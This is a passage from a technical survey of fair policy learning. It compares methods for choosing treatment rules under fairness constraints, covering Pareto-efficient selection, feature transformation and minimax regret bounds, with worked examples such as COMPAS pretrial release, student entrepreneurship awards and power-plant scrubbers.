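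An analyst who wants equal treatment rates can still use this method by trying a range of limits and measuring the treatment-rate gap of each resulting policy. If the basis includes a constant and S, and the fitted effects are accurate, each limit gives the best policy for the treatment-rate gap it produces, as long as group 1's rate has not fallen below group 0's.

### The COMPAS study

In 2023, Kim and Zubizarreta also applied the method to COMPAS data on 2,013 white and 3,175 Black defendants in the United States. The treatment was release before trial, the outcome was rearrest within two years, and the goal was to minimize rearrests. They estimated the treatment effects on about two-thirds of the data, using age, sex and number of prior arrests, and evaluated the policies on the rest. The fair version applied parity and positive balance together, both with δ = 0. The methods without fairness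 constraints included Athey and Wager's doubly robust approach and two versions of Kitagawa and Tetenov's.

| Method | Estimated risk of rearrest | Parity gap | Positive-balance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitagawa and Tetenov, e-hybrid | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Kitagawa and Tetenov, m-hybrid | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Athey and Wager | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Kim and Zubizarreta, no limit | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
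| Kim and Zubizarreta, δ = 0 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The fairness limits raise the estimated risk from 0.27 to 0.34, a relative increase of 26%, or 70 more people rearrested for every 1,000 defendants. It is hard to agree with the paper's description of this increase as small. It looks small only beside the e-hybrid rule, whose risk is 0.33 without any fairness limit, and that mainly shows how poorly the rule did on these data. The limits also reduce the parity gap from 0.32 to 0.09, a large reduction for which some decision-makers might accept the additional rearrests.

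Kim and Zubizarreta give no standard errors, so the precision of these figures is unclear. The evaluation sample had about 1,700 people. At that size, a simple proportion near 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.01, and estimates that reweight past decisions are usually noisier. Unconfoundedness is also doubtful with only three covariates, since judges know much more about a defendant. The objective counts only rearrests and leaves out the value of a defendant's liberty.

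### Transforming the features instead

Bearth and colleagues (2025) remove the features' dependence on group membership S before learning the policy. If the features a policy uses are jointly independent of S, then so is every decision based on them. This includes decisions made with sharp thresholds, where a limit on average effects fails.

For a continuous feature such as past earnings, the method replaces each person's value with their rank within their own group, so a woman at the 30th percentile of women's earnings and a man at the 30th percentile of men's get the same adjusted value. People with tied values get random ranks within the range that the tie covers. The learner fits a policy tree to the ranks, then converts each cut-off back to the original units, which gives a separate tree for each group. A cut at the 33rd percentile becomes one level of earnings for women and another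 for men. Where many people are exactly at a cut-off, the tree sends a fixed share of them each way at random. Because the cut-offs differ by group, the policy has to use group membership to assign treatment, which the law may not allow.

When policies use one continuous feature and τ rises with it in both groups, treating everyone above a common rank is the best form of parity policy, so the transformation loses no more welfare than parity itself. The learner has to estimate the ranks from a sample, but the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the error for every cut-off at once. With 2,000 people in each group, there is a 95% probability that every single-cut-off policy has a treatment-rate gap of at most about 0.07 in the population. Unlike the margins for general policy classes, this one doesn't grow as the learner tries more cut-offs.

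With several features the guarantee is much weaker, because Bearth and colleagues adjust each feature separately. Each feature is then independent of the group, but combinations of features may not be. Suppose a policy treats people who rank in the top half on both age and earnings. If the two ranks always agree in group 0 and are exactly reversed in group 1, the policy treats half of group 0 and nobody in group 1. Adjusting each feature conditional on those already adjusted would solve this, but it requires conditional distributions that are very hard to estimate. Bearth and colleagues instead recommend testing whether the final decisions are independent of the group, and for the main outcome in their Swiss application the tests still rejected independence.

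They also tried adjusting the estimated scores while leaving the features unchanged. Decisions are then still functions of the original features, so they aren't guaranteed to be fair, and the association between group and assigned programme barely fell.

Bearth and colleagues cite a proof that policy trees learned from doubly robust scores attain the best possible rate of regret, but the proof covers only untransformed features. It extends to ranks if the learner computes them from a separate sample, because the transformed features are then fixed functions of X and S. Regret is then measured against the best tree in the transformed features, which can have lower welfare than the best fair policy. Parity requires only equal overall treatment rates, so a fair policy may favour one group among the young and the other among the old, which a policy based on features fully independent of S cannot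 do. The cited rate also doesn't apply to their application, which used predictions from an outcome model instead of doubly robust scores because the predictions had performed better in other researchers' earlier simulations.

An analyst can increase fairness by averaging the original and transformed features and putting more weight on the transformed ones. But no formula connects that weight to the resulting treatment-rate gap, so the weight is not a direct equivalent of the slack δ.

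*Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data* (2024) uses neural networks to learn the transformation and provides finite-sample generalization bounds. In *FairITR*, Chen, Qian and Chen (2026) extend this approach to more than two treatments and train the representation and the policy together. They penalize the covariance between S and the network's outputs, but this only narrows the difference in average outputs, so it has the same weakness as Kim and Zubizarreta's limit. They also use an adversary, a second model trained to predict S from the network's last hidden layer while the network is trained to prevent this. They prove that at the ideal solution the hidden layer has the same distribution in both groups, so every decision based on it is fair.

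In their experiments, though, the adversary is a linear classifier, which can only guess once the hidden layer's averages are equal across groups, even if the distributions differ in other ways. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee fairness for the networks they trained. Chen and colleagues' method still performed well in a marketing trial with 64,000 customers and three treatments. Its unfairness, measured as half the sum of the treatment-rate gaps, was 0.05, compared with 0.50 for the most effective conventional method. It led 18.31% of customers to visit the website, compared with 18.40% for the conventional method.

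## Choosing among Pareto-efficient policies instead of fixing a fairness limit

Treating nobody gives every group a treatment rate and a gain of zero, so it meets any limit on the treatment-rate gap or the welfare gap. But it also denies them any benefit the treatment could have provided. Viviano and Bradic take this as a reason not to start from a fairness limit.

Viviano and Bradic consider health and social programmes, with outcomes such as health, earnings or success at school. They assume that a planner in these programmes should never lower one group's welfare unless another group gains from it, which rules out every policy that isn't Pareto-efficient. Usually many efficient policies remain, some better for one group and some for the other, and efficiency gives no reason to prefer any of them. The planner uses fairness only to choose among these, and picks the least unfair. A policy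 that is better for one group and no worse for the other is therefore always preferred, however unfair it is. Viviano and Bradic compare this to the medical principle "first do no harm".

In this approach, the choice of fairness measure determines the groups' weights, so nobody has to set them in advance. Ordinary welfare maximization instead weights each group by its share of the population, which gives a small minority little influence.

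### The capacity example

In Viviano and Bradic's example, there are two groups, the treatment effect is positive and the same for everyone within a group, and only a limited share of the population can be treated. Unfairness is the welfare gap between the groups. Treating nobody makes the gap zero, but it isn't Pareto-efficient, because treating people would help them and harm nobody. Pareto-efficient policies all treat as many people as the limit allows, and differ only in how they divide the treatments between the groups.

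Suppose the groups are the same size and the treatment raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points in group 1 and 40 points in group 0.

| Places for | Policy | Treatment rates, groups 1 and 0 | Gains in points, groups 1 and 0 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Highest average gain | 0%, 60% | 0, 24 | 12 |
| 30% | Highest average gain with no welfare gap | 40%, 20% | 8, 8 | 8 |
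| 30% | Least unfair efficient policy | 40%, 20% | 8, 8 | 8 |
| 80% | Highest average gain | 60%, 100% | 12, 40 | 26 |
| 80% | Highest average gain with no welfare gap | 100%, 50% | 20, 20 | 20 |
| 80% | Least unfair efficient policy | 100%, 60% | 20, 24 | 22 |

With places for 30%, a fairness limit doesn't cause the harm that Viviano and Bradic describe. A planner who maximizes welfare under the limit would never choose to treat nobody, and chooses the same policy as their approach does. The approaches differ when there are places for 80%. Everyone in group 1 then has a place, so the only way to close the gap is to leave some places empty. This lowers group 0's gain by 4 points without helping group 1. The efficient policy fills the places, which leaves a gap of 4 points.

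Some limits do make both groups worse off, as equalizing treatment rates did in the uniform example with no shortage of places.

The principle doesn't protect each group from loss, though. With places for 30% of people, group 0 loses two-thirds of its gain and the average gain falls by a third when the policy with the highest average gain is replaced by the least unfair efficient one. This loss has no cap because every efficient policy is a candidate, whatever its average gain.

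### When only one policy is efficient

If there are enough places for everyone and the policy may use all characteristics, including the group, treating everyone who benefits is the only efficient choice, as in the training-course example. Whether people with an effect of exactly zero are treated makes no difference. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), which compares fairness criteria for prediction errors, likewise observes that all the criteria select the same solution when each group can reach its best result at the same time.

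In the uniform example, Viviano and Bradic's planner would therefore leave the whole treatment-rate gap of 0.20, even though halving it would lower welfare by only 1%. Many decision-makers would accept that trade, but it is not possible under the strict ordering. The method reduces unfairness only where the groups are made to compete, for example because places are scarce, the rule cannot use group membership, or the rule must be simple.

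Another objection is that the law may set a fairness limit whether or not it is efficient. Viviano and Bradic respond by putting the limit into the policy class Π, so that the planner looks for efficient policies only among permitted ones. They show that the resulting policy is at least as fair as the one that maximizes average welfare under the same limit, and that switching to the latter never makes one group better off without making the other worse off.

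This reply changes the meaning of "efficient", because a policy now has to be efficient only among those the law permits. With places for 80% of the population and a legal limit of 2 points on the welfare gap, the only policy that is efficient in this sense gives gains of 20 and 22 points and leaves places for 2.5% of the population empty. A forbidden policy would be better for group 0 and just as good for group 1. The reply also works only if the learner knows which policies the law permits. A learner that has to estimate unfairness from a sample must again choose an empirical slack.

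### How the method estimates the efficient policies

The learner first needs to find the efficient policies. It can do so by maximizing a weighted sum of the groups' welfare,

α·W_1(π) + (1 − α)·W_0(π),

for every weight α between 0 and 1. In the uniform example with places for 30%, equal weights give treatment rates of 40% and 20%, while a weight of one quarter on group 1 and three quarters on group 0 gives 30% in each. Weighted sums find all the efficient policies if the learner may use lotteries between policies, but they can miss some if it may not.

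The estimation then has four steps:

1. Estimate each policy's welfare for each group from doubly robust scores.
2. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into about √n equally spaced weights, and find the highest estimated weighted welfare at each. With 400 records there are 20 weights.
3. Keep every policy whose weighted welfare is within λ_n/√n of the maximum for at least one weight. Here λ_n sets the tolerance and has nothing to do with the multiplier λ.
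4. Among the policies kept, choose the one with the lowest estimated unfairness.

For linear rules and the usual fairness measures, Viviano and Bradic write these steps as a mixed-integer program, with a binary variable for each weight that indicates whether the policy passes at that weight.

Without the tolerance, sampling error could exclude the policy that the planner actually wants. To see how large the tolerance must be, take a truly efficient policy that maximizes weighted welfare at some α, and let α_j be the nearest weight on the grid. Moving from α to α_j changes any policy's weighted welfare by at most a constant c divided by √n. Replacing true welfare with estimated welfare changes it by at most ε, which is of order √(v/n) for all policies at once with high probability. At α, the efficient policy is at least as good as the policy that wins in the sample at α_j. Both changes together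 can put it behind that policy by at most

2·(c/√n + ε).

A tolerance of this size therefore keeps every efficient policy. Since ε is of order √(v/n), a λ_n of order √v, plus a term that depends on the desired confidence level, is enough.

The tolerance also admits inefficient policies, including very poor ones at extreme weights. The smallest weight on the grid is about 1/√n, the same order as the tolerance. At that weight, group 1's welfare can fall by about λ_n before the policy fails the test, and this amount doesn't shrink as n grows. In the uniform example with no shortage of places, suppose all estimates are exact and λ_n is at least 0.02. The learner can then close the treatment-rate gap by cutting group 1's rate from 60% to 40%. This lowers group 1's average gain from 0.18 to 0.16 and helps nobody, yet the policy passes at every sample size. Restricting the weights to, say, 0.1 to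 0.9 would prevent this, because neither group's avoidable loss could then exceed about ten times the tolerance, but it would also exclude efficient policies that strongly favour one group.

### Regret measured in unfairness

Once the true efficient policies are among those kept, the argument for ordinary regret carries over to unfairness. The learned policy π̂ can be more unfair than the least unfair efficient policy by at most twice the largest error in estimated unfairness. Viviano and Bradic conclude that, with probability at least 1 − 2γ,

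Δ(π̂) − (lowest Δ among efficient policies) ≤ C·[ √(v/n) + √(log(2/γ)/n) ].

The bound holds for the treatment-rate gap, the welfare gap and a measure of how much people would gain by misreporting their group. The bound shrinks more slowly for a fourth measure, counterfactual envy, which asks whether people would do better with the other group's characteristics and treatment. Estimating envy requires predicting one group's outcomes at characteristics typical of the other. If the prediction error shrinks as n^(−1/4), the bound does too.

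This regret is in units of unfairness, so a small value doesn't mean that little welfare was lost. In the capacity example with places for 30%, the benchmark policy has zero regret but loses a third of the attainable average gain. Regret can also be negative. In the extreme-weights example it is −0.20, because the learner equalizes treatment rates by choosing an inefficient policy.

Viviano and Bradic also prove a lower bound. For any γ below 1/4 and large enough n, there are populations in which regret is at least √(c·log(1/(4γ))/n) with probability at least γ, for some positive constant c. Both the upper and lower bounds shrink as 1/√n, but the lower bound doesn't grow with the complexity v.

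The lower bound is also narrower than the upper bound. It applies only when fairness is measured by the treatment-rate gap, policies are group-blind, and the learner always returns a truly efficient policy. The paper's own method doesn't guarantee that last condition, since its tolerance allows inefficient policies. The paper leaves lower bounds for other fairness measures to future work.

### The student awards

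In the 2021 version of their paper, Viviano and Bradic applied the method to an entrepreneurship programme for undergraduates in North America. The data covered 335 finalists, of whom 26% were women and 53% had received a place. The outcome was whether the student worked in a start-up after the programme. The policy had to be a linear rule that assigned at most 150 places.

The table shows the estimated share of each group working in a start-up when the rule could use years to graduation, entrepreneurial experience, region, subject and school rank.

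| Rule | Women | Men | Weight on women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average, may use gender | 37.6% | 27.2% | 0.27 |
| Highest average, may not use gender | 28.8% | 28.5% | 0.27 |
| Same, and women must gain at least as much as men | 33.1% | 26.5% | 0.27 |
| Least unfair efficient, by treatment-rate gap | 43.3% | 20.8% | 0.92 |
| Least unfair efficient, by envy | 37.6% | 27.2% | 0.38 |

Choosing the efficient policy with the smallest treatment-rate gap raises the share of women treated by nearly 6 points and lowers the share of men treated by more than 6. Because men are the large majority, the overall share treated falls from about 30% to 27%. Minimizing envy changes nothing, because the deterministic linear rules include only a few efficient policies. When interview score and school rank are the only characteristics besides gender, minimizing the treatment-rate gap also changes nothing.

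Viviano and Bradic use these data to argue that fairness constraints can harm both groups. Requiring women to gain at least as much as men helps women and hurts men when it is the only constraint. It leaves both groups worse off than the unconstrained rule only when it is combined with a ban on using gender, which is the kind of restriction the law may impose.

The figures are also imprecise because there were only about 90 women. In a group of that size, even a simple proportion near 35% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Viviano and Bradic set the tolerance at about one millionth, which avoids the problem with extreme weights but is far smaller than their theory requires.

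They also ran simulations based on these data, with 400 students in each sample. Their method produced higher welfare for women, lower welfare for men, and lower unfairness than maximizing average welfare under a nearly exact parity limit. The unfairness measure was signed, so treating women more often than men counted as lower unfairness. On an absolute measure, the method could hardly have improved on near-exact parity.

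### Fairness first, welfare second

Bian and colleagues reverse the order by first finding the policies that are Pareto-efficient in two kinds of unfairness, then choosing the one with the highest average welfare. Action unfairness is the average squared difference between the groups' treatment probabilities at the same X, and outcome unfairness is the same measure applied to their expected outcomes.

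This order can produce the harm that Viviano and Bradic want to prevent. Suppose everyone in a group is alike, and treatment raises the success rate from 50% to 60% in group 0 and from 40% to 80% in group 1. Treating a random third of each group gives both a success rate of 53.3%, so both kinds of unfairness are zero. Bian and colleagues prove that such a doubly fair policy is essentially unique when it exists, so their method must select it regardless of average welfare. Two-thirds of the population then go untreated, although treating everyone would raise the success rate in both groups.

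Weighted sums can miss some of the efficient policies, just as penalties missed policy B. Take three policies whose action and outcome unfairness are (0, 0.6), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.6, 0). No weighted sum selects the middle one, although neither of the others is better on both measures. Bian and colleagues instead minimize the larger of the two weighted measures,

max{ α·Δ_1(π), (1 − α)·Δ_2(π) }.

At α = 1/2 the policies score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, and the middle one wins. If several policies tie, the method takes those with the smallest total unfairness. This approach finds every efficient policy without requiring convexity. (Bian and colleagues' own example doesn't show this. One of its three policies has an outcome unfairness of 0.9 instead of the stated 0.5, which makes it worse than the others on both measures.)

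Bian and colleagues measure regret in units of welfare, and it can be positive or negative. A tolerance κ keeps the benchmark among the candidates, so the learned policy's welfare falls short of the benchmark's by at most a constant times the largest error in estimated welfare. If its welfare exceeds the benchmark's, the excess is at most of the order of the distance between the estimated and true sets of efficient policies. They define the distance between two policies as the largest difference in treatment probability for any kind of person.

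Bounding the distance between the sets requires a separation assumption. The assumption is that any policy more than d away from the efficient set scores worse by at least a constant times d, either on the larger weighted measure or on total unfairness. The distance between the sets is then at most of order κ. This assumption concerns unfairness and makes the estimation possible, unlike the separation assumption about welfare that led to Sun's impossibility result.

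The assumption is hard to satisfy with deterministic rules. Moving an income cut-off by one dollar reverses the decision for the few people with incomes between the two cut-offs, so the old and new rules are at the maximum distance of 1 even though their unfairness is almost the same. This contradicts the assumption unless both rules are efficient. Without the assumption, the guarantee against losing welfare still holds, but the guarantee against gaining welfare by being less fair does not.

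Under all the paper's assumptions, the absolute value of regret is of order √(v/n) + √(log n/n), plus the root-mean-square errors of the models for the main outcome and for the outcome used to judge fairness. These errors enter the bound directly because the method uses only outcome models, so if they shrink as n^(−1/4), the bound does too. Doubly robust scores would instead multiply them by the error of the treatment model.

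Bian and colleagues tested their method on the same entrepreneurship data, with at most 179 places.

| Method | Share working in a start-up | Action unfairness | Outcome unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average welfare | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Double fairness | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Viviano and Bradic, action unfairness | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Viviano and Bradic, outcome unfairness | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

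Double fairness sharply reduces both kinds of unfairness while lowering welfare by about one percentage point. The two versions of Viviano and Bradic's method achieve surprisingly low welfare. In the fitted model, admission helps every applicant, so an efficient policy would fill all the places. The published figures don't show whether these policies did.

Pareto efficiency protects the people affected by a policy only if it is measured in terms of their own welfare. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) instead examines the trade-off between fairness and the decision-maker's utility. For some fairness measures, the efficient rules in that trade-off include upper thresholds, which favour people with a lower chance of success over people with a higher one.

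### Scrubbers on power plants

Kim, Nethery and colleagues (2026) extended Viviano and Bradic's method to treatments that affect people far away in *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference*. They studied which coal-fired power plants in the United States should install scrubbers, which remove at least 90% of a plant's sulphur dioxide emissions. A scrubber changes the air in many places, so a planner can't treat one group without affecting the other, and the groups' interests may conflict even without a budget limit.

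A model of wind and weather gives H_ij, the strength of the link from plant j to postal area i. Kim and colleagues assume that mortality in an area depends linearly on its exposure, which is the sum of H_ij over the plants with scrubbers, divided by the number of plants. A scrubber's effect on a group is then an average over the group's areas and doesn't depend on which other plants have scrubbers. Each group's welfare is again linear in the policy, so the weights, tolerance and final choice work as before, with an added limit on total cost.

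Regret, measured as the welfare gap in excess of the best efficient policy's, is of order 1/√n, where n is the number of areas. Neighbouring areas share the same air, so the proof also requires that dependence between areas fade with distance. (One of the theorems requires the tolerance to be below a certain bound, which must be a slip. A smaller tolerance makes it harder to keep all the efficient policies.)

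The data for 2005 linked 459 plants to 35,036 postal areas and 2.2 million people enrolled in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Kim and colleagues compared the quarter of areas with the most poverty to the rest. About 99% of the possible scrubbers would reduce mortality overall, but poorer areas would benefit less. Equipping every plant with scrubbers would cost about $49 billion.

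With no scrubbers installed at the start, the method found no fair policy using 10% of that budget but found one using 12%, roughly the share that the scrubbers in place in 2005 would have used. If those scrubbers had to stay, it found no fair way to add to them until the budget reached 30%. These thresholds are hard to interpret because efficient policies should exist at any budget, and one of them must be the least unfair. They probably reflect an additional requirement or the way the program approximates the efficient set.

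Kim and colleagues also report that the fair policy benefits the subgroups less than a policy that maximizes welfare with the same budget. If both subgroups benefit less, the fair policy isn't Pareto-efficient. One possible reason is the tolerance at extreme weights.

### Welfare floors and the worst-off group

In a further analysis, Kim and colleagues required the less-poor areas to benefit at least as much as they would if the planner maximized welfare with 20% of the full budget. Meeting this floor while minimizing the welfare gap took 30% of the budget, or about $5 billion more, and left a larger gap than there was without the floor. A floor limits how much one group can lose for the sake of fairness, which Pareto efficiency alone doesn't do.

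A fairness constraint can also set a floor on a policy's performance in each subpopulation instead of comparing groups, as in *Selection of the Best Policy under Fairness Constraints for Subpopulations*, where the planner must apply a single policy to everyone. If performance is the gain over no treatment, a floor of zero means that no subpopulation is worse off than without the programme, and any higher floor rules out the option of treating nobody.

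The paper's example has two equally large subpopulations, a floor of zero and three treatments. Treatment A scores 1 in both. B scores 1 in one and slightly below zero in the other, and C scores 4 in one and −1 in the other. C has the best average but falls below the floor in one subpopulation, so A is the right choice. The learner chooses which treatment to test next and on which subpopulation, and stops when it is confident enough.

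The paper proves a lower bound on the expected number of tests. If the learner may be wrong with probability at most q, the number is at least about T·log(1/q) for small q, where

1/T = max over w of [ min over μ′ of Σ w_kl·(μ_kl − μ′_kl)²/2 ]

for normally distributed results with variance 1. Here μ_kl is treatment k's true score in subpopulation l, w_kl is the share of tests spent on it, and μ′ ranges over all sets of scores for which a different treatment would be the right choice. The learner divides its tests so as to rule out the most confusing alternative as quickly as possible. The paper's algorithm re-estimates the best division as results come in, and it matches the lower bound as q goes to zero.

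In the example, the learner doesn't need to know whether B meets the floor, because B's average is well below A's. If B scores −0.01 in the second subpopulation, the exact form of the bound gives about 90 tests for an error probability of 5%. Showing with the same confidence that B falls below the floor would take at least 53,000 tests.

The number of tests grows without limit as the best treatment's score in some subpopulation approaches the floor. The paper therefore assumes that the best treatment scores strictly above the floor in every subpopulation, which excludes the case behind Sun's impossibility theorem. In an application to the International Stroke Trial, a study of drugs against blood clots, a floor for elderly patients changed which treatment ranked best.

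A planner can maximize the welfare of the worst-off group instead of fixing a fairness limit. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* includes a version of this approach for k known groups. The learner considers all group shares within a set distance of those in the data and maximizes average performance under the least favourable ones. This is the ordinary average when the distance is zero, and the performance of the worst-off group when any shares are allowed.

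The regret bound contains a term of order √(k·log k/n) and an average of the groups' modelling errors, weighted by the least favourable group shares. If the product of a group's outcome and treatment model errors is 1/√n_s, where n_s is the number of records in the group, it is 0.01 for 10,000 records and 0.05 for 400. The smallest groups therefore tend to dominate the average, and collecting more data on them helps most.

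The answer depends on how the planner defines "worst-off". The paper measures a policy against its opposite, which treats exactly the people whom the policy leaves out, so a group counts as badly off if its untreated members miss large gains. *Maximin Relative Improvement* instead compares each group's improvement with the most that group could have. In the capacity example with places for 30%, these criteria lead to different policies:

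| Criterion | Treatment rates, groups 1 and 0 | Gains in points, groups 1 and 0 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average gain | 0%, 60% | 0, 24 | 12 |
| Best result for the worst-off group, measured against the opposite policy | 23%, 37% | 4.7, 14.7 | 9.7 |
| Equal share of each group's highest possible gain | 30%, 30% | 6, 12 | 9 |
| Highest gain for the group that gains least | 40%, 20% | 8, 8 | 8 |

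All four policies are Pareto-efficient. Measuring against the opposite policy favours group 0, even though group 1 gains less, because people in group 0 lose twice as much if they go untreated.

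## Lower bounds on regret under a fairness constraint

Most of the guarantees described so far are upper bounds on the loss of a particular method. A minimax lower bound is a value that every method's loss must reach or exceed on at least one population in a given set. That population may differ from method to method, and a method can do much better on the others. If some method's upper bound shrinks at the same rate as the lower bound, no other method can achieve a faster rate over the whole set.

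Kitagawa and Tetenov's lower bound of order √(v/n) is of this kind but involves no fairness limit, and Viviano and Bradic's bound covers only learners that return Pareto-efficient policies. The sharpest bounds with a fairness limit come from classification, the special case of policy learning in which every record includes the label the learner is trying to predict. Treating a person corresponds to predicting a positive label, and welfare corresponds to accuracy. As before, η is the probability that the label is positive, and τ = 2η − 1. Since the learner sees the label regardless of past decisions, it has no propensities to estimate, and the existing theory of how fast one can learn η applies directly.

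### Fairness-aware excess risk

In classification, regret is called excess risk. Here it is the error rate of the learned classifier minus that of the most accurate classifier whose treatment-rate gap is at most δ. Excess risk can't be used for a useful lower bound over all methods, because a method that exceeds the limit δ can have negative excess risk however large n becomes.

Zeng and colleagues therefore add a charge for violations. With W for accuracy, their fairness-aware excess risk is

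V(δ) − W(π) + λ·(gap of π − δ),

where λ is the multiplier at δ and the gap is the treatment rate of the more-treated group minus that of the other. This cannot be negative, because the best fair classifier maximizes W − λ·gap over all classifiers. It equals the average of |τ − threshold| over the people for whom π and the best fair classifier decide differently, with the group thresholds λ/p_1 and −λ/p_0 from before. A wrong decision therefore counts in proportion to how far the person is from their own group's threshold.

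In the uniform example with δ = 0.05, a classifier chosen without regard to the limit has an excess risk of −0.0028. Its gap exceeds the limit by 0.15, which adds 0.0056 at a multiplier of 0.0375, so its fairness-aware excess risk is +0.0028. A classifier that is optimal for a slack of 0.04 has an ordinary excess risk of 0.00039, but its fairness-aware excess risk is 0.00001 because the measure subtracts the multiplier times the unused slack.

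Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, object that the measure is always smaller than ordinary excess risk and may understate how hard fair classification is. As the example shows, it is smaller only for classifiers within the limit. But those are the classifiers that matter to a decision-maker who must obey the limit, and such a decision-maker loses the full 0.00039.

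If the unconstrained optimum already has a gap below δ, the multiplier is zero and the measure reduces to ordinary excess risk, which does not penalize violations. This matters little in large samples, because a classifier with nearly optimal accuracy must agree with the unconstrained optimum on almost everyone whose η is not close to 1/2, so its gap can't be much larger than the optimum's.

### Rates for smooth populations

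Zeng and colleagues place no limit on the form of the classifier, which may use the group. Instead of a VC dimension, the difficulty depends on three numbers. The number of covariates is d. The smoothness β describes how η varies with them within each group. With β = 1, η changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between two people's covariates, and larger values mean that η also has smooth derivatives. The margin exponent γ, written α in the earlier bounds, means that the share of people within t of their group's threshold is of order t^γ. (The preprint prints one margin condition with the exponent 1/γ, but the proof uses γ, so this is probably a misprint.)

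To estimate η at some point, a learner can average the labels of everyone within a distance h. About n·h^d records lie that close, so the noise is about 1/√(n·h^d), while the bias from using neighbours instead of identical people is about h^β. Balancing the two gives an error of order n^(−β/(2β+d)). By the earlier margin argument, errors of size ε lower accuracy by at most about ε^(γ+1), so the total loss is of order

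n^(−(γ+1)β/(2β+d)).

This is the best possible rate for classification without a fairness limit, and it doesn't change if there is a limit that does not bind. When the limit binds, the lower bound has a further term,

n^(−(γ+1)/(2γ)),

which comes from having to estimate the group thresholds.

The proof of this term compares two populations that differ in about 1/√n of group 1, who are clearly negative cases in one population and clearly positive cases in the other. Random differences in a sample of n records are about as large, so no test can reliably tell which population the sample came from. But the same thresholds produce gaps that differ by about 1/√n between the two populations. To bring the gap back to δ, the thresholds must move past about that share of people, which requires a move of about n^(−1/(2γ)). Anyone between the old and new thresholds should get a positive prediction in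 one population and a negative one in the other, so every classifier is wrong about them in at least one. Multiplying their share by their typical distance from the threshold gives n^(−(γ+1)/(2γ)).

The threshold term behaves unusually as γ grows, because having few people near the threshold makes individual decisions easier but the threshold itself harder to locate. The threshold must move a long way before the treatment rate changes. With n = 10,000 and constants ignored, the threshold is uncertain by 0.01 if γ = 1 and by about 0.32 if γ = 4.

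The table shows both exponents for β = 1 and d = 4. The smaller exponent in each row determines the rate because it gives the slower decline.

| Margin exponent γ | Exponent from estimating η | Exponent from estimating thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.833 | 0.625 |

The threshold term dominates only if γ exceeds 1 + d/(2β), which is 3 here. Populations with such a large γ are unusual, since γ is 1 when the scores have an ordinary smooth density around the threshold. Lower bounds of this type also usually assume that γβ is at most d, so in this example the term can dominate only for γ between 3 and 4. For most populations, then, a treatment-rate limit doesn't slow learning by this measure if the classifier may use the group.

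Zeng and colleagues also give an algorithm, FairBayes-DDP+, that attains the lower bound. It estimates η in each group and applies a separate threshold to each group, with a small offset. Hou and Zhang point out that the algorithm satisfies the fairness limit only asymptotically, so the gap may exceed δ in a given sample.

### Guarantees for any distribution

Hou and Zhang avoid negative excess risk in a different way. They keep the ordinary measure but admit only methods whose gap is at most δ with probability at least 1 − q, at the actual sample size and for every population under study. Their own method achieves this without assuming that the population is smooth or that the model is correct:

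1. On one part of the data, fit any model for η, and estimate φ, the amount that accepting a person adds to the gap between the groups. For a treatment-rate limit with the group known, φ is 1/p_1 in group 1 and −1/p_0 in group 0.
2. Predict "positive" when 2η − 1 > λφ, using the estimates. Only the number λ is still free.
3. On the other part of the data, choose the λ closest to zero for which the sample gap is at most δ − ε.

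This is a tightened limit of the kind discussed earlier, with a margin ε that holds for every distribution. The classifiers in step 2 differ only in λ, so their VC dimension is at most 2 however complicated the fitted models are. The margin therefore depends only on q and the number of records in each group. If the models are poor, accuracy suffers, but the fairness guarantee survives. The main technical conditions are that the estimated scores have no ties, which a small random perturbation can ensure when the covariates are continuous, and that δ is at least twice the margin. (Group-blind rules need a somewhat larger δ, by an amount that depends on how often the model misjudges the sign of φ.)

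The margin in the proof is far too large for practical use. Hou and Zhang's main results concern the classification version of equal opportunity, which compares acceptance rates among people whose true label is positive. For δ = 0.05 and q = 5%, their formula requires about 230 million such people in each group. They say they did not look for the smallest margin. When the classifier uses the group, each group has a single cut-off on a fixed score, so the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a much smaller margin and reduces the requirement to about 14,000 people per group. In their experiments, Hou and Zhang used an even smaller margin, which their theorem doesn't cover.

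Their upper bound on excess risk, with probability 1 − q, is of order

λ·ε + ε_η^(1+γ) + (λ·ε_φ)^(1+γ),

where ε_η and ε_φ are the largest errors in the estimates of η and φ. The first term is the price of the safety margin, because the classifier leaves up to about 2ε of slack unused and each unit is worth λ. The last term reflects mistakes about whose decisions to change. The bound requires the unconstrained classifier to be clearly inside or clearly outside the limit, and Hou and Zhang leave the case in between open.

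If the classifier may use the group, λ stays bounded as δ shrinks. Under equal opportunity, it is at most the share of the population in the favoured group with a positive label, because at that value the group's threshold for η reaches 1 and the classifier accepts nobody in it. The safety margin therefore adds at most order 1/√n to the regret. With β = 1 and d = 4, this is no larger than the error from estimating η as long as γ is at most 2, so guaranteeing fairness doesn't change the rate. For larger γ, the upper bound shrinks only as 1/√n, more slowly than Zeng and colleagues' rate, because unused slack now counts in full. Hou and Zhang conjecture that no method can avoid this slower rate.

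A learner can have such a guarantee and vanishing regret without contradicting Sun's impossibility theorem, which requires a separation in welfare between policies exactly at the limit and those just inside it. Hou and Zhang assume continuous scores, so a small reduction in the gap lowers accuracy only a little. This no longer holds for group-blind rules with a very tight limit.

### The cost of group-blindness

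To close a gap between groups, a group-blind classifier has to change its decisions for people whose covariates are typical of one group, as in Menon and Williamson's rule. This is very inefficient if the covariates are poor predictors of group membership.

Suppose half the population is of type H, with a 75% chance of a positive label, and half is of type L, with a 25% chance. The two groups are the same size, and group 1 contains 50.5% of type H and 49.5% of type L, so type is almost unrelated to group. The best unconstrained classifier accepts all of type H and none of type L. It is right 75% of the time and has a treatment-rate gap of one percentage point. Suppose a fairness constraint then limits the gap to half a percentage point.

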